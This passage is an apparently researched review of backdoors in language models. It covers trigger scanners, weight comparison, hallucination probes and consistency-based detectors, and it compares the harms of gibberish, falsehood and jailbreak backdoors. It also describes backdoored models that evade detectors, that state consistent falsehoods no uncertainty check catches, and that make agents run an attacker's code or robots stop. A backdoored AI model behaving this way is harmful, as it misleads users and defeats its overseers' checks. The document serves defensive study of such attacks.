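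A developer who has the weights can search for the trigger directly. Trying every possible phrase is impossible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 125 trillion sequences of just three tokens. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, a study from Microsoft, narrowed the search by getting models to reveal their own training data. Their scanner works in four steps:

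1. It gives the model only the formatting that normally comes before a user's message. The model then writes a message and a response itself, often repeating examples from its fine-tuning data. The scanner does this 510 times with different settings for choosing each token.
2. It groups similar outputs and looks for pieces of text that recur in them. Backdoored models repeat poisoned examples more accurately than clean ones, so the trigger is often among these pieces.
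3. It cuts the recurring text into short sequences and places each one before some ordinary questions. It then gives each sequence a score based on the model's internal activity and output.
4. It takes the ten best candidates and checks whether any of them makes the model's responses change sharply.

The score in the third step is a loss, so a lower value is more suspicious. For a candidate sequence $x$ and a set of ordinary prompts $P$, it is

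$$L(x) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P}\left(w_1 A_p(x) + w_2 H_p(x) + w_3 D_p(x)\right)$$

where $A_p$, $H_p$ and $D_p$ are the three parts of the loss for prompt $p$, and $w_1$, $w_2$ and $w_3$ set their weights. The first part concerns attention, the mechanism by which a transformer passes information between tokens. In a backdoored model, little information passes from the trigger to the tokens of the question after it, so $A_p$ is low. The second part is mainly the entropy of the output, which falls when the trigger leaves the model few possible responses. The third falls when the model's normal answer becomes improbable.

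Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the two backdoors from *Sleeper Agents*. Their scanner detected 36 of 41 models that produced a fixed hostile phrase, and 5 of 6 that wrote insecure code. Because insecure code differs from one request to the next, the second result shows that the scanner does not need a fixed target output. However, the attention and entropy signals were weaker for insecure code, since the model still has to read the request to write the program.

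The scanner flagged none of 13 clean models, but that sample is too small to establish a low false-alarm rate. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still flag none of 13 about one time in 18. The tests covered only fixed triggers planted by fine-tuning, so they do not show whether the scanner would find a topic trigger or a backdoor from pretraining.

The scanner may also work poorly for some degraded-performance objectives. A stock refusal should lower entropy as the hostile phrase does, but gibberish raises it, so that part of the score would count against the real trigger. The full formula also penalises candidates that make the model repeat a single token, as some denial-of-service backdoors do. The other parts of the score might make up for this, but Bullwinkel and colleagues did not test either objective.

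### BAIT and fixed outputs

BAIT, a 2025 method by Shen and colleagues, looks for the attacker's target output instead of the trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues explain that it relies on the strong links between successive tokens of a fixed target. If an attacker trained a model to produce a particular sentence, the model may assign unusually high probability to the rest of that sentence when given its opening words, even without the trigger. BAIT uses these probabilities to reconstruct possible targets, and a second language model then checks whether they look suspicious.

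This method requires a fixed target output, such as a hostile phrase. It might also work for a stock refusal or a false claim that always has the same wording. It would not work for random text or bad reasoning, because the output changes every time. A false claim could also pass the final check if the judging model did not recognise it as false.

On Bullwinkel and colleagues' fixed-phrase models, BAIT detected 92% of the backdoors in Phi-4-mini and 77% of those in Llama-3.1-8B, compared with 100% and 83% for their own scanner. The comparison is approximate because the study lists 12 models of each kind, and no whole number of models out of 12 gives 77%.

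### Reading the trigger from the weights

Both of these methods run the suspect model. Khilar developed another method that instead compares the model's weights with those of a trusted model. The difference is $\Delta W = W - W_{\text{ref}}$, where $W$ is a weight matrix in the suspect model and $W_{\text{ref}}$ is the same matrix in the trusted one. If the suspect model has learned to react to a trigger, $\Delta W$ should affect the trigger's tokens unusually strongly.

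To measure this, Khilar runs the original base model, which the developer already trusts, and records the internal representation $x_l[k]$ of each token $k$ when it reaches layer $l$. The method then calculates

$$\sigma_l(k) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_l|}\sum_{M \in \mathcal{M}_l} \left\lVert \Delta W_l^{M}\, x_l[k] \right\rVert \quad\text{and}\quad z_l(k) = \frac{\sigma_l(k) - \mu_l(k)}{s_l(k)}$$

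Here $\mathcal{M}_l$ is a group of matrices that receive the token's representation at that layer, and $\sigma_l(k)$ measures how strongly the changes in those matrices act on the token. $\mu_l(k)$ and $s_l(k)$ are the average and standard deviation of the same measurement in clean fine-tuned models.

The second formula is needed because all fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others. The raw scores of two unrelated clean models had a correlation of 0.78. In an invented example, one token scores 9.0 in the suspect model, while clean models average 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, so its $z$ is only 0.4. Another token scores 2.0, while clean models average 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2. Its $z$ is 6, which makes it much more suspicious despite its lower raw score. The method takes each token's highest $z$ across the early layers and reports the top-ranked token that is a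 word or a substantial part of one.

Khilar fixed the method in advance and then tested it on new triggers. In all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the token it ranked first was part of the trigger. The backdoors were meant to make the model agree with the user's wrong answer, so the output varied with the question. The formula doesn't refer to the output, so in principle the method could find the trigger for gibberish or bad reasoning just as easily, though Khilar tested only this one objective.

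A more serious limitation is that the method looks for individual tokens, so it has no obvious way to find a trigger such as an input length or a writing style. It also requires the base model and at least five clean fine-tuned versions of it. Khilar's models had fewer than a billion parameters, and detection may be much harder in larger ones. Khilar cites earlier work that classified adapters as clean or poisoned from their weights. The area under the ROC curve, where 1.00 is perfect and 0.50 is chance, fell from 1.00 for a model with 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 for one with 7 billion.

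An attacker who knows the formula can also train the model to evade it. When Khilar added the statistic to the training loss as a penalty, the method failed on both backdoors tested, and the backdoors kept their 100% attack success rate. Finding the trigger also doesn't give defenders a way to remove the backdoor. Restoring all the scanned weights to their original values left the attack success rate at 97%.

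Khilar reports that Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor in certain simple networks so that no efficient auditor can find it from the weights. Such proofs assume that the attacker constructs the weights directly, so they do not necessarily apply to an attacker who can only supply poisoned training examples.

### Hallucinations as a sign of a backdoor

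*HalluProbe* (Guo, Qin and colleagues, 2026) looks for backdoors in vision-language models, which answer questions about images. It builds on the fact that these models sometimes describe objects that are not in the picture because they rely too heavily on what is common in text. Poisoned training repeats the attacker's chosen word so often that the model becomes more inclined to use it even without the trigger, although a clear image normally hides this tendency.

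The method brings it out by adding noise to the image. If $\ell(y \mid V)$ is the model's score for token $y$ given the original image $V$, and $V'$ is the noisy version, HalluProbe chooses tokens by

$$\ell_{\text{new}}(y) = (1+\lambda)\,\ell(y \mid V') - \lambda\,\ell(y \mid V)$$

HalluProbe produces two descriptions of each image, one with a method that favours words that become more likely when the model has less visual information, and one with a method that suppresses hallucinations. It keeps only the words that appear in the first description but not the second. After repeating this for 100 images, it calculates the gap between the two most common words' shares of all the words kept. If one word makes up 6% of the total and the next 2%, the gap is 0.04, which is above the threshold of 0.023, so HalluProbe flags the model. A clean model's hallucinations vary more from image to image,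 so no word should dominate.

Guo and colleagues tested a detection method on three 8-billion-parameter models and six kinds of attack. The main attack objective was to make the model describe a person as a dog, and they also tested five other substitutions. Accuracy in the main test ranged from 87.5% to 97.9%. Because describing a person as a dog is a simple hallucination, this is one of the few detection methods tested on backdoors that produce false statements.

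However, the method depends on the attacker's word recurring, so the backdoor's output must be at least partly fixed. The method still worked when an attack planted several target words, because one of them tended to dominate. A backdoor that made a model invent different details for every image might leave no recurring word to detect. Language models without vision also have no image to obscure, so HalluProbe would need a different way to provoke hallucinations in them.

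HalluProbe's false-alarm rate would be a problem in large-scale screening. It wrongly flagged 5 of the 72 clean models and caught about 94% of the backdoored ones. If 100 of 10,000 models on a public platform had backdoors, it would find about 94 of them and wrongly flag about 690 clean models.

### Probes and steering vectors

A probe is a simple classifier applied to a model's internal activity. In 2024, Anthropic tested probes on the models from *Sleeper Agents*. For each probe, the researchers chose a layer and used labelled examples to find a direction $w$ that separated bad behaviour from normal behaviour. The probe's score on a new input is $w \cdot h$, where $h$ is the model's internal activity at that layer, and a high score suggests that the model is about to misbehave.

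The detailed results are for the backdoor that writes insecure code, so a probe can work without the backdoor producing a fixed output. But a probe classifies one input at a time, and Bullwinkel and colleagues point out that such methods need prompts that activate the backdoor. A developer who doesn't know the trigger won't have those prompts, so a probe is better suited to monitoring a model in use than to inspecting it beforehand.

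Anthropic also warned that the signal might be strong partly because of how the researchers inserted the backdoors. Success on these models does not show that a probe would work equally well on backdoors from other sources, or on backdoors that only make answers worse. "Bad behaviour" is easier to label when a model writes exploitable code than when it skips a step in a calculation.

Researchers can test a model by adding a steering vector $v$ to its activations $h$ at one layer and observing how the output changes. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* (2024) describes a way to find such vectors without examples of the target behaviour, and uses them to detect backdoors in Qwen-1.8B on a simple arithmetic task. This is closer to testing for degraded performance than most detection tests are, but it is still very different from detecting a backdoor that makes a large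 assistant's answers slightly worse.

Qin, Hua and colleagues extended this approach to finding triggers that have a meaning, such as a statement about the date, when the defender already knows what the backdoor does. They searched for vectors that produced the known behaviour and compared these vectors with interpretable features. They recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

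### Whether the defender must know the objective

The methods differ in how much they require the defender to know:

| Method | Objective tested | Fixed output needed? | Knowledge or material needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner | Hostile phrase, insecure code | No | A way to score suspicious changes in the output |
| BAIT, as tested by Bullwinkel and colleagues | Hostile phrase | Yes | A judge that can recognise a suspicious target |
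| Khilar's weight comparison | Agreement with a wrong answer | No | The base model and clean fine-tuned versions |
| HalluProbe | False description of an image | Yes, at least in part | A known backdoored model to set the threshold |
| Anthropic's probes | Mainly insecure code | No | Labelled examples, and inputs with the trigger |

Some backdoors leave traces before the trigger appears. Bullwinkel and colleagues found traces in what their models had memorised, and Khilar found them in the weights. Hughes and colleagues' claim that a well-made backdoor leaves no trace until the trigger appears is therefore too strong as a general claim. It is one of their reasons for arguing that nobody can defend against such a backdoor without knowing its objective.

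Their other, more convincing reason is that a model contains countless harmless rules that resemble backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when a user asks for Spanish. A method that finds inputs with large effects will find these too, so somebody has to decide which effects are malicious. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner can find candidate triggers without knowing the backdoor's objective, but its last step used one measure for fixed phrases and another for insecure code. A developer might have to add more measures to detect backdoors with other objectives.

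Knowing the objective may still not be enough to identify the trigger. Hughes and colleagues searched for phrases that made models comply with harmful requests. A standard prompt-optimisation method found ordinary jailbreaks but never the planted trigger. A more complex search, which measured how each token affected the weights involved in refusal, recovered the trigger 42% of the time.

That result may partly reflect the objective, since many phrases can jailbreak a model that has no backdoor. Far fewer would make it claim that McDonald's is an AI company, so searching for a particular false claim might lead more directly to the trigger, although the developer would first have to guess the claim.

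A search for phrases that degrade a model's abilities would return many that no attacker planted, because misspellings, irrelevant details and unfamiliar languages can all make a clean model perform worse. A developer could measure how each candidate phrase affects accuracy on maths problems and compare this with its effect on a clean model. This would reveal a trigger for bad arithmetic but miss one that only weakened the model's legal reasoning.

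## What can be noticed when the trigger appears

A triggered answer from a backdoored model is easier to notice if clean models rarely produce that kind of output. Clean models hardly ever reply in random characters, so even one such reply stands out. A factual mistake attracts little attention, because clean models regularly make them too.

| Objective | What an operator can measure | Ordinary output that looks similar |
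|---|---|---|
| Gibberish | Perplexity | Very little, apart from software faults and unusual symbols |
| Endless or overlong output | Number of tokens | Long reports and answers to hard problems |
| Refusal of harmless requests | Share of requests refused | Overcautious refusals |
| Harmful content | Score from a moderation classifier | Successful jailbreaks, some fiction and medical text |
| Weaker answers | Quality compared with a good answer | Poor answers to hard questions |
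| Falsehoods | Truth of each statement | Ordinary hallucinations |

Software can take the first four measurements on every response with little computation. The last two require a person or program that can check whether the response is good or true.

An operator would notice an overthinking backdoor much sooner from a list of the longest responses than from total output. If 0.1% of requests activate the backdoor and each produces 33 times as many tokens as usual, total output rises by only 3.2%, which the operator could mistake for normal variation.

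A moderation classifier can block harmful text before the user sees it, but only if the operator runs one. Someone who downloads a model with a jailbreak backdoor can run it privately without a classifier.

### How many prompts it takes

Suppose a model gives false answers to 8% of ordinary prompts and 60% of triggered ones, and the trigger appears in 0.1% of prompts. (These numbers are invented.) The overall error rate is then

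$$0.999 \times 8\% + 0.001 \times 60\% = 8.052\%$$

An operator who doesn't know the trigger could compare this model with a clean one. The number of prompts needed for each model is approximately

$$n = \frac{(z_1 + z_2)^2\,\left[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\right]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

where $p_1$ is 0.08 and $p_2$ is 0.08052. The values $z_1 = 1.96$ and $z_2 = 0.84$ give a 5% chance of a false alarm if the models are equally accurate and an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. The result is about 4.3 million prompts per model. If a person needs one minute to check each answer, that is about 36 years of full-time work per model.

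The number is so large because the backdoor adds few errors compared with chance variation. In a smaller sample of 3,000 prompts, the clean model makes about 240 errors, and chance typically moves that total up or down by about 15, while the backdoor adds fewer than two errors.

If the same trigger produced gibberish every time, the probability of at least one such reply in 3,000 prompts would be $1 - 0.999^{3000}$, or about 95%. If it worked only 60% of the time, 5,000 prompts would give about the same probability. A single gibberish reply is already abnormal, so the operator does not need to compare error rates.

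An operator who knows the trigger can also find the falsehoods easily. If the operator asks ten questions with the trigger, a model with the usual error rate gets three or more wrong 4% of the time, while the backdoored model does so about 99% of the time.

An operator who suspects only that the trigger is some topic can also check far fewer than 4.3 million answers. Suppose the prompts divide evenly into 1,000 topics, one of which is the trigger. If the operator checks 30 answers on each topic, or 30,000 in total, the poisoned topic should have about 18 errors and the others two or three. There is only about a 1% chance that at least one of the other 999 topics would have 11 or more errors. This method works only if the operator's topics match the attacker's.

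None of this helps if the trigger is a secret string that ordinary users never type. The operator could then examine any number of ordinary prompts without seeing a triggered reply, whether the backdoor is meant to produce gibberish or falsehoods.

The assumed error rate of 8% may be low for some uses. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (2025) examined 800 pairs of real questions and answers from 25 models and found hallucinations in 31.4%. The answer conflicted with known facts in 157 pairs (about 20%). Current models may do better. But at a normal error rate of 20%, the comparison in the example would need about 15.7 million prompts per model, because the backdoor would add fewer errors to a larger and more variable total.

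### Detectors that look for varying answers

Many automatic hallucination detectors look for signs that the model is uncertain. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question several times, usually ten, and group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong in the same group if each implies the other. In the simplest version, the semantic entropy is the entropy of these groups, with each group's share of the answers as its probability. Suppose ten answers give four different opening dates for a museum, which appear four, three, two and one times. The semantic entropy is 1.28. If all ten answers give the same date, it is zero, even if the wording varies.

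Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on 30 combinations of tasks and models, using Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral models from 2023. Its average area under the ROC curve was 0.790, so a randomly chosen wrong answer would score higher than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time. Ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers, reached 0.691.

Semantic entropy is meant to detect what Farquhar and colleagues call confabulations, which are wrong, arbitrary answers that change when the question is repeated. They explicitly exclude cases where a model is consistently wrong because it was trained on erroneous data, and a planted claim is such a case. If a triggered model recommends the same invented drug in each of ten answers, the semantic entropy is zero, just as it is when the model consistently gives a correct answer.

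A less reliable backdoor would be easier to detect. If the model named the invented drug in nine answers and a real one in the tenth, the entropy would be 0.33, and an even split would give 0.69. However, a backdoor with a 60% success rate across many prompts might always produce the false answer to some questions and never to others, rather than producing it 60% of the time for each question.

Semantic entropy should also work better against a backdoor that causes general fabrication, if the model invents a different date or name each time.

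### Tests on consistent errors

Tests on ordinary errors support the prediction that a consistent falsehood would pass consistency checks. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) sampled 15 answers to each question and called an error self-consistent if every sample had the same meaning as the model's most probable answer. They tested how well several detectors distinguished errors from correct answers. The table shows each detector's area under the ROC curve (0.50 is chance) on SciQ, a set of science questions. The probes were trained on answers labelled right or wrong.

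| Model | Semantic entropy, varying errors | Semantic entropy, consistent errors | Probe, consistent errors | Probes on two models, consistent errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.87 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.82 | 0.48 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Qwen-2.5-14B | 0.88 | 0.54 | 0.75 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 12B | 0.82 | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.85 |

Semantic entropy performed at about chance level or worse on consistent errors. This is partly because Tan and colleagues selected errors where all the answers had the same meaning, and such answers must have low semantic entropy. The score can fall below 0.50 because some correct answers vary more. The probes were also less accurate on consistent errors than on varying ones, which is more informative because the selection method did not guarantee that result.

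Larger models made fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many consistent errors or slightly more. If that trend continues, planted falsehoods will increasingly resemble the errors that remain in good models.

The last column of the table adds a probe on a second model, which reads the first model's answer. This helps because models seldom share consistent errors. Llama-3.1-70B made the same consistent error on only 9.6% of the questions that Qwen-2.5-14B consistently got wrong. A second model should help even more against a planted claim, provided it didn't learn from the same poisoned data.

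In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) came closer to a backdoor by planting the cause of the errors in the training data. They created profiles of 20,000 imaginary people and linked surnames to attributes such as birthplace and employer. A person's surname determined the attribute with probability $\rho$, and otherwise it was random. When asked about people missing from the training data, the models tended to give the answer the surname suggested. As $\rho$ rose towards 0.9, all the detectors, including perplexity, two measures of entropy and a probe, became much less accurate.

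The surname works somewhat like a trigger, although every training profile was accurate and the models had no separate normal behaviour to return to. The result also suggests that general fabrication may not always be easy to detect. These models made up facts about people they had never encountered, and did so confidently because they were following a learned pattern. An attacker who taught a model such a pattern might get it to produce new falsehoods that don't vary.

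Wang and colleagues found a similar effect in larger models. They used Wikipedia to measure how often the subject of a question and the model's answer appear in the same articles. When the two were closely associated, GPT-5 and other models gave more consistent answers and rated their own confidence higher, even when they were wrong. On two open models, most detectors did barely better than chance for the most closely associated pairs.

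A model may give a confident false answer even if it has learned the right one. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) reports such errors in models without backdoors, and some recurred across different settings. A backdoored model that has learned the capital of Peru might therefore show no uncertainty when it names the wrong city.

In a long answer, one falsehood can lead to others that are harder to detect. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Reliability Scales Inversely*, found that semantic entropy in four Qwen3 models was 28% to 34% lower for false claims that directly followed another false claim than for the first in a series. A model that has just invented a company may describe its products with little apparent doubt, because the description fits what it has already written. Chakrabarti compared false claims only with each other, so these figures do not show how many a detector would miss.

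An attacker can also manipulate the uncertainty signal. Zeng and colleagues built a backdoor that makes a model look unsure without changing its answers. This could cause so many false alarms in an uncertainty-based detector that the operator turns the detector off.

### Checking answers against sources

A detector that compares an answer with an outside source does not depend on the model's confidence. *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025) proposes an uncertainty method but recommends combining it with document retrieval, because errors from false internal knowledge usually show little uncertainty. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that checking citations requires an external lookup. In its tests, errors in citations went with lower entropy, the reverse of the usual relationship.

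The knowledge-graph check by Alber and colleagues is the most direct evidence that comparing output with outside sources works on poisoned models. But outside sources can also be wrong. If an attacker planted a claim by publishing it on many websites, a detector that searches the web may find those pages and accept the claim as true.

The program that compares the answer with the source also needs to be independent of the backdoored model. If that model does the checking and its trigger is a topic, the question, the answer and the retrieved passage may all contain the trigger and activate the backdoor during the check. A different model avoids this problem unless it has the same backdoor.

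People can also check an answer against its source themselves. In a user study reported in *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked AI-generated answers that contained known errors. Those shown relevant passages from the source document were faster than those given the full document, and about as accurate. Those shown a language model's explanation of whether the source supported the answer were also fast, but they relied on the AI too much and made more mistakes.

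### How often users catch fluent errors

Most users don't check every answer, so they may have to notice a planted falsehood from the response alone. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants answered 30 questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an assistant. The assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the early conversations.

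When participants learned the correct answer after each conversation, an assistant that had always been right persuaded them 67% of the time, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without this feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, and the researchers conclude that the assistants' past accuracy did not affect how persuasive they were. Users of a real assistant seldom get immediate feedback, particularly on subjects they know little about.

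In one condition, which resembles a backdoor that has just activated, the assistant gave correct advice in four conversations, with feedback, and then argued for a false answer in the fifth. Participants' confidence moved towards the false answer by an average of about 46 points, almost the same as the average shift across true and false answers. Only 24 people were in this condition, and the last question was one on which they had initially been least confident. The questions were also hard. In an earlier test, people got only 47% of them right, although each had two options.

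Flawed model output can still mislead experts trained to evaluate it. The trial *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* gave doctors in Pakistan six invented cases and optional suggestions from GPT-4o. The doctors had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. For half of them, the researchers inserted errors into the suggestions for three cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of the 44 doctors consulted the suggestions, and those who received the flawed ones scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning.

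*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment that gives clearer numbers, although it didn't use a language model. Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated about 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced readers, accuracy fell from 82% to 46%. As with a backdoor, the errors came after a good record, but they were far more frequent than those from a rare trigger, so the radiologists had more opportunities to become suspicious.

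People often notice hallucinations by signs that a well-made backdoor would avoid. In the survey *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had encountered hallucinations, and another 14% were unsure. Of those who said they had, 58% recognised them mainly by the poor quality of the content. Participants could report only the errors they noticed, so the survey probably underestimates how many convincing falsehoods they saw.

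Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed experiments on how people respond to AI errors. They distinguish between doubting, checking and relying on an answer, and point out that most studies measure only reliance. The trial with doctors has this limitation, because a low score does not show whether a doctor missed the error or suspected it and followed the advice anyway.

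Blanchard and colleagues found that general warnings about AI mistakes had weak and mixed effects. Citations and visible inconsistencies were more effective at reducing reliance on wrong answers, while explanations could make people rely more on both right and wrong answers. If the model repeats a planted claim in the same form, the user has no inconsistency to notice, so citations are the more useful aid.

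### Telling an attack from a fault

Someone who notices a bad answer may not suspect an attack. Gibberish looks like a software fault, endless output looks like a failure to stop generating, and a falsehood looks like an ordinary hallucination. Harmful text looks like the result of a user's jailbreak. *AI Hallucination from Students' Perspective* (2026) describes earlier research in which novice users often took nonsensical replies as a sign that the system was acting independently.

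An operator who assumes that a false answer is an ordinary mistake will usually be right. In the example with an 8% error rate, triggered prompts produce only about one in every 134 false answers, so an operator who investigated user complaints at random would mostly find errors unrelated to the backdoor. Gibberish is stronger evidence of a backdoor because a clean model rarely produces it. If a clean model produced it once in 100,000 prompts, about 99% of the gibberish in the example would come from the trigger.

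The operator can also use a saved prompt that produced gibberish to find the trigger. The operator removes half of the prompt and runs the model again. If the gibberish continues, the trigger is in the remaining half. Otherwise, it is probably in the removed half. Repeating this about ten times narrows a prompt of 1,000 words to one. This works when the trigger is a word or short phrase, but not when it is a writing style or an input length, and it can fail if the trigger consists of several separate words.

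An operator can use the same search to find what triggers a false answer, but must first know that the answer is false and must keep the question intact in every test. If the trigger is the subject of the question, the operator can't remove it without changing the question.

Finding the condition that causes a failure does not prove that anyone planted the failure. Wang and colleagues' work on surnames shows that an accidental pattern in accurate data can produce confident errors under a particular condition. CrowdStrike found that political terms made DeepSeek-R1's code less secure, but thought it unlikely that the model had been deliberately trained to do this. To prove an attack, an investigator would need other evidence, such as the poisoned examples and a record of who supplied them.

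## Who is harmed, and how badly

The total harm from a backdoor depends on how bad each activation is, how often activations happen, and how long they continue before somebody stops them. As a rough estimate,

$$H = s \times r \times T$$

where $s$ is the average harm per activation, $r$ is the number of activations per day, and $T$ is the number of days from the first activation until somebody stops the backdoor. The average includes activations that do no harm, such as a false answer that the user ignores.

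The table uses invented numbers to compare three backdoors: one that produces gibberish, one that gives false advice, and one that jailbreaks the model. A common topic, which users mention 1,000 times a day, triggers the first two. Gibberish wastes about a dollar's worth of each user's time. Most users ignore the false advice, but one in 100 loses 200 dollars by following it. The attacker uses the jailbreak only ten times, and each use has a 1 in 100,000 chance of leading to an attack that costs a billion dollars.

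| Backdoor | Activations | Average harm per activation | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gibberish, stopped after 2 days | 2,000 | 1 dollar | 2,000 dollars |
| False advice, stopped after 300 days | 300,000 | 2 dollars | 600,000 dollars |
| Jailbreak | 10 | 10,000 dollars | 100,000 dollars |

False advice does 300 times as much harm as gibberish here, mostly because it lasts longer. The jailbreak's total is much less certain because it depends on the chance of an attack, which is too small for anyone to measure well enough to settle the ranking. If that chance were 1 in 10,000, the expected harm would be a million dollars, and the jailbreak would be the worst of the three.

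A jailbreak backdoor mainly threatens third parties, because the person who types the trigger wants the output and may use it against somebody else. A denial-of-service backdoor mainly harms the operator, who pays for wasted computation or loses customers, although users lose time too. A backdoor that causes weaker answers or falsehoods mainly harms the user who relies on them, but it can also harm other people. For example, a doctor misled by a false answer can injure a patient, and insecure code can harm the people whose data the program stores.

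Sometimes the operator is also the user. ITPro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* gives the example of supply-chain models, where poisoned data can spoil a company's forecasts and disrupt its production.

### The argument that degrading backdoors matter less

Denial-of-service, ability-degradation and hallucination backdoors can together be called degrading backdoors. One argument for worrying less about them runs as follows:

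1. A harmful-content backdoor can give somebody dangerous knowledge.
2. A degrading backdoor gives nobody dangerous knowledge.
3. People soon notice degraded output, so the operator can stop the backdoor before it does much harm.
4. Degrading backdoors therefore matter less.

Researchers used 250 documents to plant a backdoor that makes a language model produce gibberish. The security news site OODA Loop quotes them as saying that this behaviour is "unlikely to pose significant risks in frontier models". They did not extend this judgement to bad reasoning or falsehoods.

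A harmful-content backdoor gives an attacker dangerous knowledge only if the model has that knowledge.

A degrading backdoor can harm people without teaching anyone to do harm. A patient who takes the wrong dose because of a false answer is in danger even if the answer contained nothing forbidden.

People soon notice when a backdoor makes a model produce gibberish, but not when it makes the model state falsehoods, which an operator may need millions of prompts to detect. Even when people notice at once, it may be too late if the backdoor activates in many copies of the model at the same time. Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026) describes Lazarus, a method that plants a backdoor by changing fewer than ten rarely active neurons, without retraining the model. In one example, a change of date made an agent download and run the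 attacker's code.

A date could also trigger a degrading backdoor. If 10,000 agents ran the same model, they could all fail at midnight, before anyone could respond to the first failure. If people had downloaded the model, its developer could not withdraw their copies.

The argument therefore works best for gibberish in a chat assistant, where activations are spread over time and a person reads each reply.

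### The argument that they can matter more

The opposing argument compares degrading backdoors mainly with jailbreak backdoors:

1. Ordinary users activate degrading backdoors by accident, so there can be many activations.
2. Users do not notice the errors, so the activations continue for a long time.
3. An attacker can often get harmful text in other ways, so a jailbreak backdoor adds little.
4. Degrading backdoors can therefore do more harm.

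A backdoor can activate by accident only if its trigger comes up in ordinary use, as a common topic does. This can also happen with backdoors that steal data or take control of a computer, but not with jailbreak backdoors. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) reports that Wen and colleagues call their length-triggered data theft a "time bomb". Ordinary requests could also set off the planted command in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*.

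DeepSeek-R1's behaviour supports the claim that errors can go unseen, though it probably involved no attack. CrowdStrike published its findings about politically sensitive terms and insecure code ten months after the model's release. SecurityBrief Asia quotes CrowdStrike's warning that these terms make the code less secure on average, though they do not make every program insecure. In the Tibet example, the rise from 19% to 27.2% meant about eight more vulnerable programs in every 100. A developer who found one would have had little reason to blame the location named in the prompt.

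Backdoor errors rare enough to escape notice may also do little harm. Suppose one coding request in 1,000 contains a trigger term. In a million requests, the triggers would add about 82 vulnerable programs to the 190,000 the model would have written anyway. A backdoor like this matters only if its trigger is common or its errors are much worse than ordinary ones. An attacker can make the errors worse, for example by choosing the most dangerous wrong dose of a drug, which a model would seldom produce by chance.

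A jailbreak backdoor adds less harm when the model is already vulnerable to other attacks. VentureBeat mentions that Cisco achieved a 100% jailbreak success rate on DeepSeek-R1, which a backdoor could not have improved. People who download an open model can also fine-tune it to remove its refusals, so they do not need a backdoor.

Stronger safeguards make a jailbreak backdoor more valuable. If a request succeeds with probability $p_b$ using the backdoor and $p_0$ using the best other method, and a successful request does harm $s$ on average, the harm that the backdoor adds per request is

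$$s\,(p_b - p_0)$$

Suppose the backdoor works 95% of the time. It raises the attacker's success rate by 5 percentage points on a poorly protected model, where other methods work 90% of the time, and by 93 points on a well-protected model, where they work 2% of the time. The best-protected models are often also the most capable, so $s$ is probably larger for them. The claim that harmful text is easy to get elsewhere is therefore weakest for the models that could help an attacker most.

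An attacker who used a jailbreak backdoor in a hosted model might still have to get past safeguards outside the model, such as a separate classifier.

A jailbreak backdoor may have appeared in a deployed model by accident. Lakera, a security company, reports that typing a certain phrase removed the safeguards of xAI's Grok 4. Lakera suggests that the training data contained so many jailbreak prompts from the social network X that the model learned to associate the phrase with compliance. It links to a post on X but gives no direct evidence about the training data, so the cause is uncertain.

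Neither argument holds for every degrading backdoor. A jailbreak backdoor does the most damage in a capable model that has strong built-in safeguards but weak external checks. A hallucination backdoor does the most damage when many people act on the model's answers without checking them.

### The same backdoor in different systems

The same behaviour can be harmless in one system and dangerous in another. Obidov, Akki and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Sabotage*, studied this kind of attack on simulated four-legged robots. A language model received a summary of the robot's surroundings and its recent movements, then chose the next movement. The attacker supplied the controller and hid a rule in its system prompt. When the robot had made a certain rare sequence of movements, the model had to issue the attacker's command. In slightly simplified notation, the robot's next action is

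$$a_t = \begin{cases} a_{\text{attack}} & \text{if the sequence is in the recent movements} \\ a_{\text{normal}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Nobody trained this rule into the model, so the attack is closer to prompt injection than to a backdoor in the strict sense. But the harm depends on the command, however the attacker planted the rule. Obidov and colleagues describe a complete stop and a collision as possible results of the same attack. They measured only the stop and illustrated the collision in a diagram.

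Each robot had four minutes to leave a room. The researchers tested three language models, three robots and three room layouts, with ten trials of each combination. When they inserted the trigger sequence into the robot's history, the robot failed to leave in 269 of 270 trials. In the other trial, the robot started so close to the door that it left before the attack began. Without the trigger, the robots left in 240 of 270 trials, or 89%.

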